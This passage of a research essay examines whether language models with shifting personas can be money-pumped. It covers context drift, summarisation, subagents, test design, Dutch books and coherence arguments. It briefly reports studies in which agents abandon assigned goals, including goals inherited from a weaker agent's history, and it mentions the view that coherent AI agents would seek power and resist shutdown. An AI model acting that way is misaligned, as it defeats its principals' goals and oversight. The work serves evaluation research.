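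Some apparent changes come from how the question is presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports checks on 30 models that involved swapping the order of two options and replacing the labels a and b with x and y. A choice that flips under these changes is a response to the order or labels of the options rather than their content. A pair of options that fails such a check in fresh conversations can't be used to measure persistence.

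Answer length can also affect which preferences a model expresses. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of small models from their short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and then from the order in which the models presented five, ten or twenty arguments. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. If an agent answers in one word at the start of a task and in a long plan at the end, the difference in format could explain a changed preference. A test should therefore use the same answer format at both points.

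### Separating persistence from copying

If the first answer is still in the conversation, the model may repeat it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives this as a reason not to put related questions in one chat, since a preference the model has already stated can influence its later choices. Rewording the options makes simple repetition harder, but a capable model will still recognise the question.

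A better safeguard is to use new pairs, such as "A or B?" early in the episode and "B or C?" later. In the three-persona example, a model that has picked A over B will pick B over C with probability 1/2 if the persona has lasted, and 2/3 if the model has redrawn it. About a hundred episodes should usually be enough to tell those two extremes apart, but estimating a small r this way takes far more.

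Another option is to keep the first answer out of the conversation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of the context at several points in long coding sessions, asked their questions in the copies, and then discarded them. The original sessions continued without the questions or answers in their context. They call this method snapshot-then-probe.

This solves the copying problem when estimating r but can create the opposite problem. The text can keep a persona stable only after it contains evidence of that persona, so two copies of the same early snapshot may produce different personas even if the model would never contradict itself within one conversation. Disagreement between copies measures how much of the mixture is still open at that point. If ten copies of one snapshot agree with one another but snapshots from different episodes disagree, the text has fixed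 a persona in each episode. If the copies of every snapshot split in the same way as the pooled choices, the text has not fixed a persona.

Ding and colleagues also compared each real session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The same comparison would improve the repeated-pair test. A researcher could ask the second question immediately, after filler, or after real work to distinguish the effects of noise, context length and context content.

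### What studies of drift measure

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to the repeated-pair test in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the same question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. When the other model tried to persuade it with information, this rose to 72.7 percent. Redraws from a fixed mixture would change the position at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, so the conversation must have changed the mixture.

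Tasks without deliberate persuasion had smaller effects. Across six models, reading long political texts or doing research changed between 1.7 and 27.2 percent of stated positions on political questions. Changes after reading tended to follow the politics of the text, so many were probably one-way shifts.

The lowest figure, 1.7 percent, was for GPT-5 after research. This might mean that GPT-5's personas last well, or only that it gives nearly the same answers in every fresh conversation. Converting these results into q requires the pooled share for each question and the rate of change with no task in between. A trader would also care more about actions than statements. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 choose an action that implied a position, the choice changed after research in 9.9 percent of cases.

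In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The axis is the direction in this activity from the average role towards the default Assistant. Each model held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four settings, with another model playing the user. Activity moved slightly away from the Assistant in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's range. It moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

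The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's position on the axis, with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.53 to 0.77, but very little of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. This looks more like a response to the user than a random redraw. A trader who makes the same kind of plain offer each time is therefore unlikely to move the model much, but one who switches between business and emotional confession might well get different personas.

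But a persona's position on the axis doesn't determine its ranking. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model gave harmful answers more often when playing the demon. Two personas at the same point could therefore have opposite preferences. A model could also move far along the axis by becoming more poetic and still prefer A to B and B to C. Position after one turn did correlate moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next, so the axis is somewhat informative about behaviour.

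Ding and colleagues found more drift in coding than Lu and colleagues did, using a different measure and much longer sessions. They gave 23 models parts of a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps, written by Claude, as context, and then asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted a cautious programming assistant. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler.

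In a typical change, the model went from saying "I don't have preferences" to choosing Python. It became more willing to state a preference, but it might have picked Python all along if the researchers had forced it to choose. The change could still matter in a trade, since a model that says it has no preferences may decline every offer until something makes it less guarded.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but other judges disagreed even about its direction. The timing is more informative. The shift had appeared by the first measurement, a tenth of the way into the session, and then declined slightly. Transcripts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. This pattern is consistent with a single early change of persona, which in the three-persona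 example can never cost more than two extra fees.

Work on attractor states, the patterns of behaviour that conversations between models settle into, also suggests that drift may stop. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into numbers representing its content and style, and asked each model for its stance after every turn. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than in the debates with copies.

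Stance did not always change with style. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, and some GPT models that had to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok is the clearest case here of style drifting without opinion, since its replies grew more like its partner's while its stance stayed extreme. However, a stance on one topic covers much less than a ranking of several options.

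Personas assigned by a prompt are a different case, because the instruction usually stays in the context. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models told to be cold became warmer over 100 turns, and sarcastic ones became less hostile. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures something closer to preferences, by comparing the values a simulated person expressed in its first two conversations with those in its whole history. Few individuals drifted, but the simulated population as a whole was skewed towards values centred on survival. A model can evidently keep its characters stable and still produce the wrong mix of them.

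Studies of goal drift measure how well an agent keeps following an instruction, which a persona might abandon without changing its preferences. However, *Technical Report* (2025), which tracked agents over more than 100,000 tokens, links goal drift to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context, and a long run of accepted swaps is such a pattern. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) names accumulated context as one of three likely causes, along with adversarial pressure and the agent's own values. The record that identifies a persona might therefore, if it grows long enough, also make the model more likely to keep accepting swaps.

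### Summaries and shortened histories

An agent on a long task can fill its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The surrounding software then usually prompts the model to summarise its work, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can cause a redraw if the summary leaves out the choices that identified the persona.

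In the three-persona example, a model whose context shows that it swapped C for B and then B for A will not trade A for C. If the summary gives only the model's current item, A, and its balance, the model will accept that trade with probability 2/3. Adding one line to the summary that lists the two swaps would prevent this.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured what summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the existing version. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the prompt had an explicit instruction to preserve constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

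In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary dropped 19 percent of 269 constraints from users. It dropped 6 percent of the requests for features but 37 percent of the instructions about what to leave alone. A refusal to give up A resembles an instruction to leave something alone. If summaries came once every 50 offers and each had a 37 percent chance of causing a redraw, r would average about 0.007. This is a guess at the scale of the problem, since the study didn't involve trading.

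Past trades may survive summarisation better than rules do. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 summary prompts from widely used agent systems, most of which ask for decisions and next steps. It also points out that an agent can't tell a plan the summariser invented from a fact about its situation. If a summary ends with "next, swap B for A", a new persona may therefore carry out the swap even though it prefers B.

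Style seems to pass through summaries almost unchanged. Ding and colleagues found that style scores changed by an average of −0.03 points across 169 compactions, on a scale of 0 to 3. Someone monitoring only the agent's tone would probably not notice that it had lost its rules or its record of trades.

In one experiment, cutting off old text without a summary did less harm to broad aims. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) showed models only the latest 12 to 120 of 188 trials. Most made less accurate choices, but their pattern of goals hardly changed. However, this pattern is across whole families of models, so it would look the same if individual runs changed goals and the changes cancelled out.

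None of these results shows how likely a model's ranking is to change when its context is summarized. *RECAP* (2026) trains agents to write better summaries by comparing how the same model behaves with its original context and with the shortened one. A researcher could use the same comparison to measure this likelihood, by offering the model the same swap many times in each context and comparing the acceptance rates. In the example above, the acceptance rate would be zero with the full history and 2/3 with only the summary.

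### Handoffs to other agents

Many agents delegate parts of a task to subagents, which run in separate sessions with their own context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for formalising mathematics in which a subagent sees only its instructions, notes and files, not the conversation of the agent that launched it. If the notes don't mention earlier choices, the subagent's first choice is a fresh draw from the model's personas.

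The draw may also come from a different mixture. In *SemaClaw* (2026), an agent framework, each subagent has its own lasting identity document and uses it to interpret its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gives some idea of how much such framing matters. Llama 3.3 70B chose between pairs of countries on traits such as beauty and culture, in settings that ranged from a news outlet to a school. Its choices differed significantly between settings in 31 of 60 comparisons, when chance alone would give about three. Rewording the question within a setting made a significant difference in only 3 of 30.

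A trader doesn't need randomness to exploit such a difference. If the main agent always prefers A, the subagent always prefers B and both spend from one account, the trader can sell A to one and B to the other for as long as they keep passing the item back and forth. Each agent would pass both persistence tests on its own, so the researcher has to ask one question before the handoff and the other after it.

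Some software avoids the problem by passing on the whole context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Anthropic's coding tool starts fresh, but a "fork" inherits the full context. An inherited history can also pass on bad behaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a simulated stock market kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when given the history of a weaker agent that had already abandoned it. Direct measurements of preferences across handoffs are hard to find, and this result suggests that they should cover both fresh starts and inherited histories.

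### Parallel calls and restarts

An agent may also send several requests to the model at once. The model writes each reply without seeing the others, so unless the shared context has already fixed a persona, it draws a persona independently for each one, and r is effectively 1 between them.

Suppose the model in the three-persona example owns one each of A, B and C, and three parallel calls each manage one item. The trader offers B for C in one call, A for B in another and C for A in the third. All three calls accept with probability (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30 percent. The model then owns the same items as before but has paid three fees. A single persona handling all three offers would refuse the one that gave up its favourite and accept the other two. A researcher can test for this by sending the questions "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" in parallel from the same snapshot and counting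 how often the answers form a cycle.

A restart has a similar effect over a longer time. Suppose a trading agent begins each day with a new conversation, and its software saves the balance and the item but not the earlier choices. Even if each persona lasts all day, the model draws a new one every morning. The new persona starts with an item that another one bought, and pays one fee on average to reach its own favourite, provided it gets at least two offers. The agent would lose about 365 fees in a year, though a test confined to a single day would measure r as zero. To detect the loss, a tester can ask about the same pair before and after the restart, with the balance and holdings carried over as they are in use. If the two answers disagree as often as answers from separate conversations, the operator should save the list of past trades along with the balance.

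## Running a money-pump test on a model

To find out whether a trader can pump a particular model, a researcher can offer it the swaps in a pooled cycle and vary how much of the episode the model sees. If the model completes the cycle only when it can't see its earlier choices, then seeing them was keeping it in one persona. If it also completes the cycle with the full transcript in view, it is probably changing personas. No published experiment seems to make this comparison. The closest experiments calculate bets against a model's forecasts or put prices on its preferences.

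### Setting up the trades

The researcher first needs three items with a pooled cycle. These may be hard to find, since Song and colleagues found few violations of transitivity in Llama models. A search through thousands of triples will turn up some that cycle by chance, so the chosen triple needs to be retested on fresh data. If the model's true preference is 2/3 to 1/3 on each pair in the cycle, 100 new choices per pair give a nearly 90% chance of finding a significant majority on all three. The retest should use the wording of the real offers, including the fee, because a cycle among free choices may disappear when swaps cost money.

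Suppose the triple behaves like the three-persona example. The model starts with C and some coins, and the trader makes 30 offers in the usual order (B for C, A for B, C for A), repeating any that the model refuses. The items should be useful only at the end of the episode, since a persona might otherwise reasonably pay to have its favourite for a while. The starting balance should be random, for example between 500 and 1,000 coins if each swap costs 5. If every episode started at 500, the model might infer from a balance of 490 that it had already paid for two swaps.

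The researcher runs these trades in four conditions:

- **Full transcript:** the model sees every earlier offer and answer.
- **Choices deleted:** the software removes the earlier offers and answers but keeps the current holdings and the rest of the episode, such as work the model did before trading began.
- **New conversations:** each offer opens a fresh conversation that states only the item held and the balance.
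- **Assigned persona:** each offer opens a fresh conversation, but the prompt assigns the same persona every time.

The table gives the average number of completed laps in 30 offers under three accounts of what keeps a persona in place.

| Condition | Other text in the episode fixes the persona | Only the earlier choices fix it | Nothing fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
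| Choices deleted | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| New conversations | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Assigned persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new conversations show whether the trades work at all. If the model completes no laps in them, its failure to complete laps with a full transcript is not evidence about persistence. Laps under an assigned persona suggest noise or a persona whose own preferences are cyclic.

*Revealed Rationality* recommends fixing a role within each batch of consistency tests, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. But the role itself can affect consistency. The same paper cites work by Wen (2025) in which roles such as "economist" made models' spending choices much less consistent with any single utility function. The researcher should therefore use separate questions to check that the assigned persona ranks the three items consistently.

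Results between the extremes suggest occasional redraws. About 69 percent of episodes would contain a lap at r = 0.1, and about 9 percent at r = 0.01. If 100 full-transcript episodes contain no laps, r is probably below about 0.3 percent.

Laps of the cycle are a better measure than accepted trades. Twenty accepted trades could come from ten episodes in which an A-B-C persona bought its favourite in two steps, or from one episode in which the model went round the cycle six times. Total losses are also a poor measure, because they depend on the size of the fee. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Multiplying every stake can make the loss as large as one likes, so the paper records only whether a Dutch book exists. A trader can't raise a fee without limit, because the personas will eventually refuse,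 but the total loss still means little unless one knows the fee.

### Controls

If the fee is trivial, a lap may show only that the model doesn't care about a few coins. The researcher should repeat the test at several fees, up to the price at which the model starts refusing swaps in fresh conversations. *Steering the Herd* (2025) provides evidence that models can respond sensibly to prices. A language model stated how likely a purchase was to pay off, then received offers at different prices. It mostly bought when the price was below its stated probability and mostly declined when the price was above it.

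Imaginary money is a harder problem, because the model may have no reason to value it. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) notes that it is difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation, and hard to justify assuming that it has any particular utility function. One remedy is to let the coins buy something the model uses later in the episode, such as web searches for a question it has to answer. The trader can also occasionally offer to swap the model's item for an identical copy at the usual fee. A model that pays for the copy either doesn't value the coins or accepts whatever it is offered.

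Running the cycle backwards also helps detect a model that accepts every offer. In the three-persona example, a model that redraws its persona for every offer accepts each forward swap with probability 2/3 and each reversed swap with probability 1/3. Over 30 offers, it pays an average of 20 fees forwards and 10 backwards. A model that accepts every offer pays 30 in either direction.

To control for order effects, the researcher should give the items random labels and put "keep" first in half the offers and "swap" first in the rest. It is also better to ask the model to choose between two holdings, such as "C and 700 coins" or "B and 695 coins", than to ask a yes-or-no question, because Armstrong found that an earlier "yes" can shift a model's later answers.

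Repeating a refused offer may put pressure on the model. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they gave in. They scored each model from −1 to +1 on whether it defended its more confident answers more often. The averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.88, but on one set of factual questions Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89, meaning it gave in more often when it was more confident. A persona might likewise give up an item it prefers because the trader keeps asking. The tester can explain in the initial prompt that the software automatically repeats every declined offer. If the model still becomes more likely to accept after several refusals, while its choices about the other pairs stay the same, pressure is a better explanation than a new persona.

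The researcher should also count refusals to take part separately from refusals to swap, because a model that won't take part looks like a persona content with its item. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) wanted to give several models a questionnaire about their own wellbeing, but most of the commercial models declined up to 80 to 100 percent of the time.

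Finally, a model may refuse the third swap only because it recognises the money pump, a textbook example in philosophy. To make this less likely, the trader can use everyday goods instead of letters and mix in unrelated offers, with the same number of unrelated offers in every condition. If the model reasons in writing, the researcher can check whether that reasoning mentions a cycle.

### Pumping an agent that knows what is coming

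A trader who hides the scheme from the model can't show that the model is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one showing that otherwise rational agents who violate some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. The agents must know in advance what decision problem they face, because an agent can lose money to someone better informed without being irrational. Rabinowicz similarly describes a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent.

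An operator who only wants to know whether the model would lose money can keep the later offers secret, but a philosopher who wants to criticise the model's preferences has to announce them in advance. Both versions are worth running, because a model that completes laps only when the later offers are unannounced has a much less serious weakness than one that also completes laps when they are announced.

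An agent who knows the schedule can escape the ordinary money pump, as the far-sighted stamp collector did by stopping after one swap. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty considers the objection that such an agent would refuse even the first trade. His example is Jones, who has a pint of vanilla ice cream and prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate.

In Rabinowicz's reply, which Dougherty and *Money-Pump Arguments* both discuss, the exploiter repeats any offer that Jones refuses and makes three offers in total. Refusing then no longer guarantees that she keeps the vanilla. She will accept the last offer whichever flavour she holds, because she always prefers the next one. Reasoning backwards, she finds that she will also accept the second. She will therefore end up with vanilla if she accepts the first offer and chocolate if she refuses it. She prefers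 vanilla, so she accepts all three offers and pays to get back what she had.

This reasoning assumes that Jones would trust herself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. That is questionable, since one mistake might be evidence that she will make another. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the problem with an upfront pump, in which the agent's first choice is whether to pay a fee to end the trading. Paying is the rational choice and ends the trading at once, so the argument needs no assumption about how the agent would behave after a mistake.

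Dougherty's version removes the need for prediction. Jones has a pint of each flavour, and the seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, then her strawberry for chocolate, then her chocolate for vanilla, each for a small fee. Whatever she does about the other two offers, accepting the first gives her an extra pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and a little money, which she prefers. The same reasoning applies to each of the other swaps, so she accepts all three and ends up with one pint of each flavour, as before, but less money.

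Dougherty acknowledges assuming that Jones's ranking of the flavours doesn't depend on how many pints of each she has, and that her choices don't affect one another. A language model that updates on its transcript breaks the second assumption, because each swap it accepts changes which persona is likely to answer next. A model that redraws its persona without using the transcript satisfies it.

### A persona that expects to be replaced

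Dougherty's pump would therefore work on far-sighted personas even if each knew that another would answer the next offer. If the model owns one each of A, B and C, a persona that prefers B to C gains from swapping C for B whatever its successors do with the other items, so it has no reason to refuse. If the persona were redrawn before every offer, the model would accept all three swaps about 30 percent of the time, as often as it does in parallel calls.

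When the model holds only one item, a later persona can trade away whatever the current persona buys. With two items, as described earlier, far-sighted personas refuse every offer until the last. The three-item case is more complicated. Suppose the model draws a new persona before every offer, only the final item matters, and everyone knows how many offers remain. Suppose also that each persona values its top item one unit more than its middle item, and its middle item one unit more than its bottom item.

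At the last offer, each persona takes the item it prefers. At the offer before that, only a persona holding its least favourite item accepts. A persona holding its middle item refuses to buy its favourite, because two times out of three its successor would swap that favourite for the item the first persona likes least. If it waits, its successor will probably buy the favourite anyway.

The more offers remain, the less a choice affects the final item. Once the most that any persona could gain is less than the fee, every persona refuses, and so does every persona before that. The trader's income then depends on the size of the fee and hardly at all on the number of offers:

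| Fee, in units of value | When a persona might pay | Average number of fees |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 1 | Last two offers | 1 |
| Between 1/9 and 1/3 | Last four offers | 2 |
| Between 1/27 and 1/9 | Last six offers | 3 |

With a fee of 0.1 units, the trader collects an average of three fees in 30 offers from personas that look ahead, compared with 20 from those that don't. Looking ahead keeps the trader's average total below one unit at any fee. However, this protection works only if the personas know when the trading will end and expect their successors to reason the same way.

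Foresight can also lead a persona to pay to end the trading, as in the two-item case described earlier. Suppose the trader announces the upfront pump to a model that holds A, and the later offers of B and then C are free. If the model doesn't pay and a new persona answers each offer, it has only a one-in-nine chance of still holding A at the end.

An A-B-C persona would pay up to 10/9 units to prevent this, and a C-A-B persona up to 4/9. A B-C-A persona wouldn't pay anything, since A is its least favourite. If the fee is below 4/9, the model has a 2/3 chance of paying for an item it could have kept for free by refusing both swaps.

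A persona that expected to last through all three steps would never accept the upfront offer, because it could refuse any swap it disliked. A model that accepts is therefore acting as though its later choices might go against its present ranking. If the model declines, the result is ambiguous, because a model may resample its persona without expecting to.

### Guaranteed profits from bets against forecasts

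The best measurements of exploitability so far concern probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session. Because some ranges combine others, the answers should be consistent with one another.

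In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. At those prices, someone could buy a bet on each separate range, sell an equal-sized bet on the combined range, and profit by about 0.011 per unit of total stake whatever the stock did.

Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest profit anyone could guarantee in this way, though nobody placed the bets. The average ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but this profit is a poor measure of accuracy because a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong.

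Changing personas probably doesn't explain much of the loss for GPT-OSS-120B. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the loss only modestly. Most of the loss came from stable answers that were inconsistent with each other. A trader could find the same kind of weakness in a model's preferences, and the assigned-persona condition would help detect it.

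When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. The equivalent in trading is to have one persona settle all the offers together. Irrelevant remarks could increase the profit tenfold. One of the worst was a note from the user saying that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70 percent. A trading test therefore needs identical wording across conditions, except for the difference being studied.

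*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) comes closer to a money pump by considering bets made one after another. Each bet looks fair to the forecaster when it is offered, but together they guarantee a loss. Such a series exists whenever the forecaster's present probabilities differ from the average of those it will hold after updating. If D is the largest difference for any event, someone can extract at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth as a sure loss, which is 20 percent when D is 0.25. But personas can agree on every forecast and still rank goods differently, so a model with no such difference could still be money-pumped.

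### Beliefs, prices and actions

A researcher needs to offer a model actual trades rather than just ask what it prefers, because the model may not act on its stated preferences. Pal and colleagues asked seven models for the probabilities of events on a forecasting site, showed them the market's odds and had them bet. No model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probabilities more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The direction of a model's bets changed little when the researchers gave it a different goal to maximise, so the bets were more consistent with one another than with the stated probabilities.

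The prompt described the market as fair, which may explain part of the mismatch. A model that believed this might adopt the market's probabilities and then have no reason to favour either side. The models' age may also matter. They date from 2024 and 2025, and in September 2026 Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models.

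If the researcher asks the model to state its ranking, this should be done in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model may stick to the ranking it has stated. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* similarly keeps beliefs and actions in separate contexts.

Tagliabue and Dung tested how prices affected the choices of three Claude models exploring a virtual building. Each of its four rooms held one kind of message: topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. In one version, the model had 200 coins and, once it had read four messages, was charged 20 to enter the room with its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. Another version paid the model 2 coins to enter its favourite room and 20 to enter the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions in each version and ten more without prices.

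Across the 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what the models said they preferred and what they did, though the correlations were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. This suggests that a priced test can detect real preferences. The models bought visits and never had to give up one good for another, so the test wasn't a money pump. They also saw a log of up to 100 of their latest actions, so the setting is most like the full-transcript condition.

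*Revealed Rationality* cites one study that addresses money pumps against language models by name, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, from a 2025 conference in Paris. According to Andrews, they observe that incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences leave language models directly exploitable, and they reduce the problem by processing the models' outputs afterwards. As he describes it, the exploitation follows from the intransitive ordering, as in Goldstein's argument. That would establish a pump for a trader who can get the same answers again at each step, but it leaves open whether the model would still give those answers if it could see its earlier trades.

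A first live test might use a model fine-tuned on a narrow task. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but narrowly fine-tuned models typically did so often. If even those models complete no laps with the full transcript in view, the transcript is probably what prevents the exploitation. A frontier model would be harder to exploit, and the trader would need goods that its personas actually rank differently.

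## What exploitability shows about whether capable agents become coherent

A trader's ability to money-pump a mixture of personas does little to support the argument that capable agents become coherent. The losses are real, but they can occur even when every persona has consistent preferences. A developer can also stop most of the losses without giving the model one utility function across all its episodes.

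### The coherence argument and the theorem it needs

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, lays out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, there are situations in which it will pursue a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

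Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, refusing every swap dominates paying three fees to end up with the item one started with. People who use the argument often add that expected-utility maximisers are likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

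Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility from avoiding vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky goes further and describes a large family of theorems that all point to expected utility. Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite proves the first premise.

| Result | What it establishes | What the first premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
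| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | A link to dominated strategies |
| Savage's and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Similar results; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | A link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
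| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they rest on assumptions that an advanced agent might not satisfy. Thornley focuses on completeness because the arguments for the other three axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* all assume it.

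An agent can have no preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

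A persona mixture looks much like this when treated as a single agent. Suppose the model picks A over B two thirds of the time. An indifferent agent would always take B if it came with an extra coin, but the coin barely changes how often the mixture picks B, because each persona strongly prefers one option to the other.

A trader can try to exploit an agent that has a preferential gap between A and B if the gap remains when A loses a dollar. The agent may swap A for B and then swap B for A minus the dollar. Thornley's answer is that the agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps B after giving up A. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A minus the dollar to B.

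According to Thornley, this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The agent still doesn't maximise expected utility, so it is a counterexample to the first premise. The proof that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices.

Some critics who commented on the post objected to its title, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly about coherence in some sense. Thornley responded that a broader definition still leaves the first premise unproved, which seems right. Critics also asked for an example of a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. One commenter suggested a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, one that copies the incomplete preferences of humans, and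 one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations. A model with many personas might be another example.

A more serious reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences and a good memory will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, because it keeps acting consistently with its past choices. Thornley answers that the coherence argument can't predict anything until we specify what the preferences are about. Someone who pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavours, but not if they care about the sequence of trades. Once we specify this, we can tell from an agent's behaviour that its preferences are incomplete.

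The reply faces a further difficulty with language models. A model runs in many separate episodes, and its choices may settle differently depending on the episode's history. Each episode could then come to look coherent even if the model has no single ranking across them.

### Grace's weaker claim

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that incoherence creates incentives to become more coherent, a claim that needs no theorem. These incentives could affect the agent itself, the people or processes that produce it, or its success in competition with more coherent agents.

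Grace was responding to Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace argues that an agent's actual preferences matter too. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the original $5 one. One could invent a utility function that this behaviour maximises, but if the assistant simply wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

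Grace doesn't know how strong the incentives to become coherent are, and points out that humans have remained incoherent in some ways for hundreds of thousands of years. She also leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. This question is pressing for a persona mixture because it has several sets of standards.

### Who loses the money

A persona that lasts through an episode loses nothing by its own ranking. If the model samples new personas during the episode and its swaps lead back to the item it started with, it has paid for the swaps and gained nothing. Each persona chose well by its own ranking, but all three would have preferred to refuse every swap.

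When a language model makes a bad trade, the owner of the account loses money. The trade doesn't change the model's weights unless someone uses the result in training. Buchanan and Foster describe the danger as a trader exploiting cyclic choices to take wealth from the principal, the person who delegated the decision.

The owner can lose money even when every persona is satisfied, as with the account that loses about 365 fees a year because a new persona takes over each morning. The owner may also dislike what the personas buy. If the owner prefers C, a persona that ranks A over B over C and pays two fees to swap C for A wastes the owner's money even though its choices are consistent. Making the persona more coherent wouldn't help, because its ranking would still differ from the owner's.

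### Is the whole mixture one agent?

The best reason to treat the mixture as one agent is that its personas agree that the lap is bad for them. They share an account, and all of them would be better off by their own rankings if they could coordinate. Grace discusses groups that have the same problem even without a trader to exploit them. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort introducing and reversing policies, even if none of them tries to undermine the others. Two people with different destinations who keep taking turns driving won't get far toward either one.

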